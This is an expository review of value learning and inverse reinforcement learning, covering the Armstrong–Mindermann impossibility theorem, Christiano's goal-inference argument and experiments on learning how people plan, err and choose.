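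Other no-free-lunch theorems cause few problems in practice. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a simple one usually predicts the next point well. Favouring simplicity in this way, known as Occam's razor, might also lead a robot to the right planner and reward function.

To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then construct three pairs they call degenerate, which fit any policy, are nearly as simple as possible and would be useless to a robot.

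One degenerate pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, like the person with the fixed habit. A robot using this explanation would have no reason to do anything, including keeping coffee off the keyboard. Another pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, nobody ever makes a mistake, and the smoker who wishes to quit wants every cigarette. The last pair gives a reward of −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. A robot using this explanation would try to stop people from doing what they normally do.

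A short program can build all three pairs from any other pair that fits the policy. It first applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy. For the habit pair, it builds a planner that ignores rewards and always returns that policy, and pairs it with a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it uses the policy to build a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does, and pairs it with the greedy planner. It then negates both parts of the greedy pair to get the last one. Armstrong and Mindermann break the program down into six basic operations and argue that each takes little code in any reasonable programming language. For example, finding the action with the highest reward takes a single loop.

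If these steps never add more than c bits to a program, then each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits the policy, whatever that pair is. This proof doesn't depend on what people are like.

The same reasoning applies to a reward function and its negative. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) because the two minus signs cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only a few more bits to write down. Even if a robot found the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, an explanation with exactly the opposite preferences would be about as simple.

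Occam's razor may not favour the sensible explanation over its negative, because the sensible one need not be shorter. Small differences in length can matter. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so if the minus signs added 10 bits to the negative, the original would be 1,024 times as probable. But in the cup example, the sensible version has more minus signs. The rational person maximises −1 × extra time − 3 × passes over the laptop. The anti-rational person minimises 1 × extra time + 3 × passes over the laptop, which is the same calculation with fewer minus signs. Engineers often write problems in this second form and call the numbers costs. A robot has to determine whether a number is a reward or a cost, and it can't do so from the length of the program.

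Other measures of simplicity have the same problem, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. If the measure also counts running time, the habit pair still scores well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that works like the habit pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

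### The part that is a conjecture

These proofs show that bad explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but they leave open whether the sensible explanation is any more complex. By sensible, Armstrong and Mindermann mean that it agrees with human judgements about what people want and when they are being irrational. If that explanation were the simplest, a strong enough preference for simplicity might still select it, but they conjecture that it isn't.

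They give three reasons. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of every such bias in every situation. Second, judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people have disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, thinkers have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

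The first reason is weaker than it looks. Any program that reproduces a person's behaviour must also reproduce what they would pay for chocolate and wine, so this complexity counts against every explanation. The shortest way to generate the behaviour might even be to simulate someone with wants and biases. In that case, the degenerate pairs would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The second reason is better, because the behaviour may not show which parts of it are mistakes. If two observers with the same data can disagree about that, the data alone probably don't settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe the long search for a theory as indicative rather than as proof.

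The result also depends on the choice of programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. The length of the shortest program for a pair differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore limits its claims to reasonable languages, in which the basic operations are short, and acknowledges that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. This limits the theorem but doesn't help the robot much, because a designer who chose a language to make the sensible pair short would already have to know which pair was sensible.

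One of three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft for a 2018 machine learning conference complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people, and added that existing methods perform well enough despite the known ambiguities. Another pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem, and objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that the sensible pair was complex even for someone who knew the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded this reviewer about the complexity assumption but not about the earlier proof. A later version of the paper presents the claim about complexity as a conjecture. The lack of experiments matters for this conjecture, which is about people, but not for the theorems, which hold for any policy.

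Another objection is that the same argument might rule out inferring the laws of physics from observation. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and one could invent a degenerate law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists successfully use Occam's razor to reject such laws. Armstrong addresses this comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* by imagining a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so physicists needn't care which is true. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make the same predictions, but a robot that acts on one may do the opposite of a robot that acts on the other.

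A reader commenting on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every day but would really prefer not to, and someone who has never tried heroin but would really want it. Each description fits the behaviour if it is combined with a suitable theory of the person's mistakes. The contrast with physics is not complete, since physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions. But they can often check the answer with an experiment, while no experiment on behaviour shows which of a person's choices were mistakes.

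### How people read one another

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people also have little trouble allowing for each other's irrationality. If behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, we need to explain why people's guesses agree and how they allow for irrationality so easily.

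Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to people as well, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Cognitive science offers some support. Rawat and Rust describe work by Baker and colleagues, who modelled the understanding of other people as inverse planning. In this account, the observer doesn't have to discover how people plan, but already has a model of it and uses it to infer the wishes and beliefs behind an action, even when those beliefs are false.

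Agreement between people is only evidence that they share assumptions, and those assumptions could be wrong. The differences between Americans and Indians show that people evidently pick up some of their assumptions from those around them, so the claim that they did not learn these assumptions from observation needs qualifying. But a child who learns from adults which actions are mistakes has to assume that the adults' judgements can be trusted.

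Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and a preference stance. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats something as having beliefs and desires because this helps to predict it. The preference stance aims to find out what people want in order to satisfy it. The habit pair serves only the first purpose, since it predicts everything a person does but attributes no wishes to them.

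### Christiano's argument and later replies

Paul Christiano had described the same gap in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). His "easy" problem removes every practical obstacle by giving a system unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system then has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

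The argument starts from the hope that AI systems will make better decisions than human experts. A more accurate model of human behaviour only makes a system better at imitating people. To outperform them, it must identify which parts of their behaviour not to copy, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". Machine learning researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, but a model can predict behaviour accurately without separating people's mistakes from what they want. Christiano also doesn't expect cognitive science to solve this problem, because a principled account of what the human brain optimises would probably point to reproductive success, which people don't want a robot to maximise for them.

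Christiano offered no proof, and accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. The Google Maps results fit this view, since random noise modelled error well enough to predict routes. Christiano's doubts concern tasks like designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences. One reader replied that a system could protect people's agency, their ability to act for themselves, whenever their preferences are unclear. This may be sensible, but it rests on the normative assumption that agency matters more than the other things people might want.

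Another response is to look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her reward function in one case is the negative of her reward function in the other. An observer who could see how she reached her decision would know whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she expected to win or to lose. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning, and working that out also requires assumptions.

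A third response is to collect behaviour from tasks where the reward function is already known. Schwarzer and colleagues accept the impossibility result and conclude that researchers must either assume how people turn rewards into behaviour or learn it from such data, as some experiments have done. Learning it this way avoids the impossibility result because the known rewards aren't inferred from the behaviour. Researchers still have to justify their claim to know those rewards, and their assumption that people act the same way in tasks where the rewards are unknown to researchers.

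### What remains of value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have AI systems learn what people want, rather than having designers write it down. It fails if a system can use only behaviour and can assume nothing about the people it observes. But the theorem does not imply that designers have to assume much. In the cup example, it is enough to assume that people want something and get it more often than they would by chance, which excludes the anti-rational person and the person who wants nothing.

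Deciding whether the smoker wants to smoke also requires an assumption about how their choices relate to their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that what a robot can conclude depends on how strong this assumption is. If the robot assumes only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time, it can learn which action they prefer in each state but nothing general about how they rank the others. If it assumes that the person is noisily rational, it can estimate the whole reward function, with a limit on the error that depends on how often the person visits each state. The paper notes that this stronger assumption is unrealistic, because a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

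The choice of assumptions also needs a justification, and it is unclear who should give it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even the person is an unreliable authority on which of their own actions are mistakes, because people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and most people are partly blind to their own biases. Leaving the choice to the robot is worse, because it might conclude that people who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement must have wanted it. A robot that treats someone as irrational can also often increase that person's supposed reward by making their decisions for them.

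## Learning how people choose along with what they want

Even if a robot has to assume something about how people choose, its designer can assume as little as possible and have it learn the rest from data. The argument for this is that people make systematic mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Guessing at a particular bias can be worse. If the robot decides the student puts too much weight on the near future, it may conclude they enjoy writing late at night and delete the draft so they can write it again.

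People's mistakes can also reveal more about their preferences than perfect choices would. In the cup example, someone who always chooses perfectly takes the detour every time, whether passing over the laptop costs them 2 or 20. With β = 1, a noisily rational person takes the short path on 27% of trips if that cost is 2, 12% if it is 3 and 5% if it is 4. A robot that knows β can therefore estimate how much the laptop matters to the person from how often they take the short path.

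In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that many systematic errors can help a robot infer what people want. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems and gave the robot the correct model of each. Seven of the eight, at some strength, let the robot infer the reward better than perfect rationality did. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this by starting to overtake on the wrong side. The robot benefits only if its model is roughly right. Treating such people as noisily rational could leave it worse off than not watching them at all.

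Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers can't choose a real person's biases or check the robot's estimate against that person's true reward function. For the same reason, most of the evidence on learning the planner comes from simulations.

### Two weak assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn the planner without being given a list of biases. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that the robot can combine evidence from many of them. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. It also does not escape the impossibility theorem, because someone who pursues the opposite of their own preferences could do so in every task. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what the person wanted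 in some of the tasks.

The planner in this study is a neural network that takes in a map and a reward for every square and returns the probability of each move. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard method that calculates the value of each state by looking one step further ahead in each round. A program can train the network by holding the rewards fixed and adjusting the network until it predicts the person's moves. The program can also infer the person's preferences by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards until the predictions match the moves.

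When the robot knows some of the rewards, the program learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. When the robot knows none of them, the program first trains the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. It uses this near-optimal planner to make a first guess at the rewards behind all 8,000 demonstrations, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. The program assumes that people are close to optimal only to set this starting point, and nothing in the later training favours optimal planning.

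The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. A demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators. One was optimal, and one was too short-sighted to notice distant rewards. An overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The last two put too much weight on the near future, so smaller rewards along the way could tempt them. One of these failed to foresee the temptation, while the other took a longer route to avoid it. Shah and colleagues also simulated a noisy version of each, for a total of 12.

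The researchers scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned. They tested the two usual fixed assumptions with the same kind of network, so that the comparison did not depend on the network. The table gives the average scores, split by whether the demonstrators were noisy.

| Method | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
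|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes people are optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes people are noisily rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact optimal planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

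Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, mostly because it worked for both noisy and noiseless demonstrators. Assuming optimality did just as well on the noiseless demonstrators, even though five of the six had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and going there and staying is close to the best plan. These grids were therefore a fairly mild test of systematic bias.

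Learning the planner helped most clearly with the noisy versions of the two demonstrators who overweighted the near future. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when the robot assumed noisy rationality. Starting from a near-optimal planner instead gave 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming noisy rationality. For these two demonstrators, the robot seems to have needed examples in which it already knew what the person wanted.

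### Good predictions from bad rewards

The version without a near-optimal start used the same network and the same 8,000 demonstrations, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Shah and colleagues then moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's next move. This version had the highest accuracy for all 12 demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start.

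The two tests give different results because they use the inferred rewards differently. A prediction combines the rewards with the learned planner, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. To help someone, the robot uses the rewards with a different planner, one that tries to maximise reward, and the errors no longer cancel. The anti-rational explanation in the cup example predicts every detour, but a robot that maximised that explanation's reward function would carry coffee over the laptop.

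The network can also give high numbers in the reward map almost any meaning, provided that it learns to interpret them accordingly. The near-optimal start fixes their meaning beforehand, because the network begins by heading for squares with high rewards, and later training only has to adjust how it gets there. Without that start, the score was 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that an ordinary planner could not use the numbers at all.

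The exact planner showed the reverse pattern. It predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, when guessing among five moves would get 20%, but the rewards it inferred earned 98.1%. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy, but the networks still predicted far better. Christiano's warning about judging models by their predictions applies here, because choosing the model that predicted best would have meant choosing one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

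Better predictions are still useful to a robot that only has to work around people. The noisily rational model treats a person's mistakes as independent of one another. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assign probabilities to whole policies, so a robot that sees someone make a mistake early on can expect the same mistake later. The robot updates these probabilities while it watches a single episode. This method predicted human behaviour as well as imitation learning did, with far less data. But the grid results show why accurate prediction is not evidence that a robot knows what people want.

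### Why the exact planner failed on noisy people

Shah and colleagues included the exact planner to measure how much the network's approximations reduced performance. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. They concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, and that robots would need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed one until better networks were developed.

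For the noisy version of the same demonstrator, however, the exact planner scored only 8.7%. An optimal person never takes a pointless step, so a robot that assumes optimality has to treat every random step as deliberate and can explain it only by changing its estimate of the reward. It may infer that a square the person blundered into is valuable, or undervalue the square they were trying to reach. In the cup example, the 12 short trips likewise forced the robot to set the two penalties equal when it allowed for no mistakes.

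The network that assumed optimality did just as badly as the exact planner on this demonstrator, scoring 8.5%, so the planner's exactness was not the problem. The network scored 90.7% when it allowed for noise. The damage also depended on the demonstrator, since the exact planner still scored 92.1% on the noisy underconfident one.

These figures weaken the conclusion that learning does more harm than good. The exact planner led the network with known rewards by about 9 percentage points on noiseless demonstrators and trailed it by about 44 on noisy ones. The exact planner is therefore the better choice only if the designer already knows that the person rarely slips, which is one of the things the robot was supposed to learn. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both on the noisy demonstrators, but its designer would have had to know about the noise.

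### Estimating skill and preferences together

A less ambitious approach keeps the noisily rational model and learns only how reliable the person is. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) treats expertise as a person's ability to choose the actions that best serve their own aims. It represents expertise with a temperature, 1/β, so a higher temperature means less skill. The robot is given the features that could matter and how actions change the state. It starts with a uniform prior over combinations of feature weights and temperatures, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

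β can be interpreted only relative to the size of the weights, so Carreno-Medrano and colleagues fix that size. A robot can then infer how a person weighs a short path against avoiding a forbidden area, but not whether they care a lot or a little about both.

In simulations, people of high, medium or low skill steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. When the robot assumed the wrong skill level, its regret was about 100 times as large as when it estimated skill and preferences together. The setup favoured joint estimation because the researchers deliberately chose the wrong skill level from a different group, and the robot's candidates always included the true values. Leaving the true values out made regret about six times as large. Searching a continuous range of values instead of a fixed list reduced this problem but took about four times as long.

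The researchers also tried the method on recordings of six real people. Each had marked roads and forbidden areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot through it once. One person's route took 176 steps and broke the direction rules of the roads 40 times. The robot attributed this to low skill, and the best route for the preferences it inferred took 110 steps and broke no rules. That route looks like a better version of what the person was trying to do, but the researchers could not check the inferred preferences because nobody knew the true ones. For the same person, the robot put zero weight on avoiding the forbidden areas, even though the person had drawn them and never entered one, perhaps because keeping to the roads already kept the robot out of them.

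For another of the six, the robot could not tell whether the person was a skilled driver who didn't care about the roads or a less skilled one who didn't care about the forbidden areas. This is the same ambiguity between planner and reward as in the impossibility theorem, but here it arose with a real person and only 95 candidate explanations.

Describing skill with a single number still treats every mistake as random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) also allows for one kind of systematic error. In its model, several demonstrators share the true weights θ, but each acts on slightly wrong weights, θ + ε, and has their own β. The program estimates all of these together. To update θ, it adds up the differences between each demonstrator's observed and predicted features, multiplying each by that person's β so that reliable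 people count for more. The paper reports good results on simulated and human-generated demonstrations.

This model cannot detect an error that everyone shares, because behaviour depends only on the sum θ + ε. If the program lowers the laptop weight in θ by 2 and raises it by 2 in everyone's ε, its predictions stay the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other weights fit the data as well as the true ones. If everybody underestimates the risk of spilling coffee, the robot cannot distinguish this from their caring little about laptops.

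More recent work replaces the single number with a detailed theory of why people make mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the scene. A driver tends to include an object if it improves the plan enough to be worth the attention, but habit also matters, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice. The driver then acts optimally, as if only the objects in the picture existed.

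The robot in this study already knows the reward function and estimates the drivers' habits. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and recorded 125 drives by each. The robot could estimate a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a cone carried a small penalty, while hitting a parked car carried a penalty ten times as large and ended the drive. When the penalty is large, nearly every driver pays attention whatever their habits, so it is hard to infer those habits from their behaviour. The researchers also applied the method to simulated drivers in real road scenes, but not to human drivers.

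### People who are still learning the task

Most of these methods assume that a person's policy stays the same while the robot watches. But someone using a new kitchen, or steering a robot arm for the first time, will change their behaviour as they learn. Several researchers have tried to infer preferences from these changes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward function that explains each change in a learner's policy. The observer sees every policy in the sequence, including its parameters, which would be impossible with a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions, but it assumes that the learner improves by a particular mathematical rule and in small steps whose size the observer knows, assumptions that suit a learning program better than a person.

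*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) assumes that a person keeps an estimate of each action's value, updates it after each attempt and makes noisily rational choices based on the current estimates. The robot knows the learning rule and sees the outcome of each attempt. In the simplest example, one button usually delivers an apple and sometimes a banana, and the other does the reverse. If each button instead delivers each fruit half of the time, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so the robot can't learn from their choices which fruit they like.

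A person who doesn't know this yet will reveal which fruit they prefer. Suppose they press a button and get an apple. They then value that button at 1 if they like apples and −1 if they prefer bananas, while the other button stays at 0. With β = 1, an apple lover presses the same button again with probability 0.73 and a banana lover with probability 0.27. If the person presses it again, the robot's estimate of the probability that they like apples rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The person's reaction to the apple is evidence of their preference, even though the reaction is a mistake.

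In Giles and Chan's simulations on a 5 × 5 grid, learners were more informative than people with a settled policy when choices were fairly noisy (β = 2), and less informative when choices were reliable (β = 10). The robot began by giving the right reward function, one of 25, a probability of 4%. If it wrongly assumed that a learner's policy was settled, that probability had barely risen after 181 attempts. Knowing that the person was learning helped even when the robot had the details wrong. With one kind of learner, the probability reached at least 20% under most of the learning rules the robot might assume. The early attempts misled the robot most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Giles and Chan tested no real people and leave open whether people learn this way.

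*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes weaker assumptions and proves results from them, without experiments. In the weaker of its two models, where the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, the robot can assume that the person's most recent action in a state is the best one there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot's total loss under this rule is at most the bound on the person's loss plus the number of states.

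The robot cannot learn much more than this, because someone who always takes the detour makes no mistakes whether they want to keep the laptop safe or don't care which path they take. The robot cannot tell these two cases apart however long it watches, so in the worst case its error about the reward function never shrinks.

In the stronger model, the person is noisily rational, their estimates of value approach the truth, and the robot knows β. The robot counts how often the person takes each action and infers the differences in value from those frequencies. If the person takes the detour 88 times and the short trip 12 times, and β = 1, then the detour is worth ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2, more than the short trip, as in the original example. Choices the person made while their estimates were still inaccurate distort the frequencies, but they matter less as more choices accumulate. The method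 works only if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because the formula gives no value for an action they never take.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

A robot does not need to model how people make mistakes if it knows roughly how much reward people lose by making them. It can then keep every reward function under which the person's loss is small enough, instead of selecting one. Researchers call this set the feasible reward set.

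Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, showed that imperfect demonstrators can make this set smaller, but their method still needed one optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed that requirement. They assume that all the demonstrators are doing a task with the same true reward function, and that the designer can state an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. Each demonstrator's behaviour rules out some reward functions, and the robot keeps the rest.

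Suppose a robot is estimating the penalty people assign to passing over the laptop, on a scale where the extra time of a detour has a penalty of 1. One person always takes the detour and loses at most 0.5 per trip through poor choices. The laptop penalty must then be at least 0.5, since otherwise the short path would be more than 0.5 better. Another person with the same preferences always takes the short path and loses at most 2.5 per trip, so the laptop penalty can be at most 3.5. Although the second person may choose less carefully, their behaviour gives an upper limit on the penalty, which the first person's behaviour does not.

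The limits don't specify why people make mistakes, so the mistakes can be systematic. They also exclude the anti-rational person who wants the laptop wet, because that person would lose 2 in reward per trip by taking the detour. But a person's behaviour can never rule out a reward function that makes that behaviour optimal. For the smoker who wishes to quit, the set of possible reward functions will always include one in which the smoker likes cigarettes, unless someone else with the same preferences behaves differently.

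Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of candidate reward functions. They also give conditions under which the set shrinks to reward functions that make the truly best behaviour optimal. This can happen even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as their different strengths together cover enough of the task. They simulated a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each leading to another square, where each demonstrator knew of only one portal. They then measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method that gave every demonstrator the same β, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method learned to favour what the demonstrators did most often.

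They also tested the method on a small language model with five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. No real people took part in either test.

The feasible set still contains useless answers, such as a reward function that gives the same reward to everything. To choose among them, Kim and colleagues look for the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrators from some policy the designer knows or assumes is worse. This requires another assumption about how good people are at the task.

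The method also depends on the stated limits. If the designer had said the careless person loses at most 1.5 per trip, the robot would have concluded that the laptop penalty was at most 2.5 and excluded the true value of 3. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers who don't know the limits should start with loose ones and tighten them while checking the results on separate data. Given the results on Shah and colleagues' grids, that check would need to measure something other than how well the robot predicts what people do.

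## Specifying in advance what people might care about

Shah and colleagues' robot needed thousands of demonstrations to learn how people plan, but a household robot may see its owner carry a cup only three times. The case for specifying in advance what people might care about is that so few observations can identify a person's preferences only if there are few possibilities to choose from. A choice between two paths has two possible outcomes, so ten choices can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, preferences. If a reward function could be high or low at each of 100 places in a kitchen, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and ten choices would at best narrow them to about 2⁹⁰. The robot would also have learned about places rather than things, so most of what it learned would be useless once the owner moved the furniture.

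### Features with unknown weights

The cup example uses the most familiar kind of built-in structure, a weighted sum of features in which the designer chooses the features and the robot learns the weights. In the demonstration experiments of Bobu and colleagues, the features were the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and how far the cup came inside a protected zone around the laptop. Each weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1. After the researchers rescaled each set of weights to the same overall size, only 19 different combinations remained, so the robot could check every one. Twelve people then guided the arm from a shelf to the table while keeping the cup away from the laptop. For ten of them, the robot inferred with high confidence from a single demonstration that they cared about the laptop.

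The designer also has to define each feature, and people may understand it differently from the designer. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a single demonstration often wasn't enough for the robot to infer what they wanted. The robot measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then ran just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as a poor attempt at the best path. The robot identified the right feature after combining all 12 demonstrations.

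### A few types of people

A robot with a list of features still has to learn the weights again for each new user. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, argue that this takes too much data, and that a small number of strategies covers most of what people do. Their robot learns the reward functions of a few types of people beforehand, and only has to work out which type a new user belongs to.

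The method sorts users into types, based on recorded sequences in which a person's actions alternate with the actions that the person chose for the robot. Each type is a table of how likely each action is to follow each other action. A program starts with random tables and assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most probable. It then recalculates each table from the sequences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers choose the number of types by finding the point at which adding another no longer makes the groups much tighter. For each type, the program finds a reward function with Abbeel and Ng's method of matching average features. When a new user arrives, the robot treats the user's type as a hidden variable. It keeps a probability for each type, updates these probabilities after each action, and plans actions to earn the most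 reward on average, given its remaining uncertainty.

In the cup example, suppose 60% of the recorded people protect laptops and 40% care only about speed. A single detour raises the probability that a new user is the protective type from 0.60 to 0.83. If the protective people in the recordings also kept their cups level, the robot will start keeping the new user's cup level too, although it has never seen whether this user minds a tilted cup. The robot can learn quickly because it infers several preferences at once, but it will be wrong about anyone who combines them in an unusual way.

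Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method on a job in which a person refinished the surface of a box while an industrial robot held it. Fifteen people provided demonstrations, from which the program found four types that differed in whether the robot moved the box left or right and whether it also tilted and lowered it. Another 36 people then did the job in three ways. They told the robot aloud what to do, worked with a robot whose reward functions an expert had written by hand, or worked with the robot that had learned its reward functions. The researchers analysed results from 30 of them, after excluding two incomplete surveys and evening out the groups.

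Participants rated the learning robot as better at anticipating their actions than the voice-controlled one, and as more responsive than the expert's version. On average they finished in 102.8 seconds with the learning robot, 107.4 with voice control and 111.4 with the expert's version, but these differences were not statistically significant. Each person worked from four assigned positions, and the researchers expected the best placement of the box to depend on the position. The learning robot was significantly faster than voice control from two positions and significantly slower from one. Because the positions were assigned, the four types may describe positions as much as kinds of people, so the study is only weak evidence that a few types can cover people's own preferences.

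### Preferences as soft constraints

A single reward function that covers everything also has to make the robot do its job. In the cup example, the detour scores −1 and the short path −3, so a robot that was free to leave the cup on the shelf would do so and score 0. The comparison works only because both paths deliver the cup. Narcomey and colleagues avoid this problem by separating what the task requires from how the user would like the robot to do it. The designer writes the requirements as goals in a planning language. The user's preferences are soft constraints, which the robot satisfies unless they conflict with a goal or require too much effort.

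Since the goals are known, the robot only has to learn the preferences. In the experiments, simulated users saw ten pairs of movements that all completed the task, and for each pair they picked one movement or expressed no preference. A neural network predicted what each user wanted on the three matters the researchers had listed, two about cupboards and one about the order of tasks. A single choice can be ambiguous. If a user prefers a movement in which the robot closes the cupboards and also serves snacks before setting out the dishes, either could be the reason. The researchers therefore trained some networks to predict how probable each possible preference was, given the user's choices.

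They generated about 2.6 million simulated examples and used 60% of them for training. The table shows how often each method got all three matters right. The baseline, which involves no learning, picks at random from the preferences consistent with all ten choices.

| Simulated users' choices | Baseline | Network trained on error-free choices | Network trained on slightly noisy choices (β = 10) |
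|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90% | 72% | 68% |
| β = 10 | 53% | 63% | 65% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 17% | 22% |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 13% | 17% |

The baseline is wrong about some users even when they make no errors, because more than one preference can fit their ten choices. The networks handle mistakes better, but at β = 1, which Narcomey and colleagues describe as a typical level of noise, even the best one was wrong about nearly four users in five. Narcomey and colleagues did not test any real people. The method also treats the three matters as equally important to everyone, so it can't represent a user who cares a lot about closed cupboards and only slightly about the order of tasks.

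### When the list leaves something out

Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, points out that almost any designer would think of efficiency, but listing everything people might care about is difficult and perhaps impossible. Even if the designer remembers that people want a robot to carry coffee around a laptop and not come too close to them, "around" and "close" mean different things to different people.

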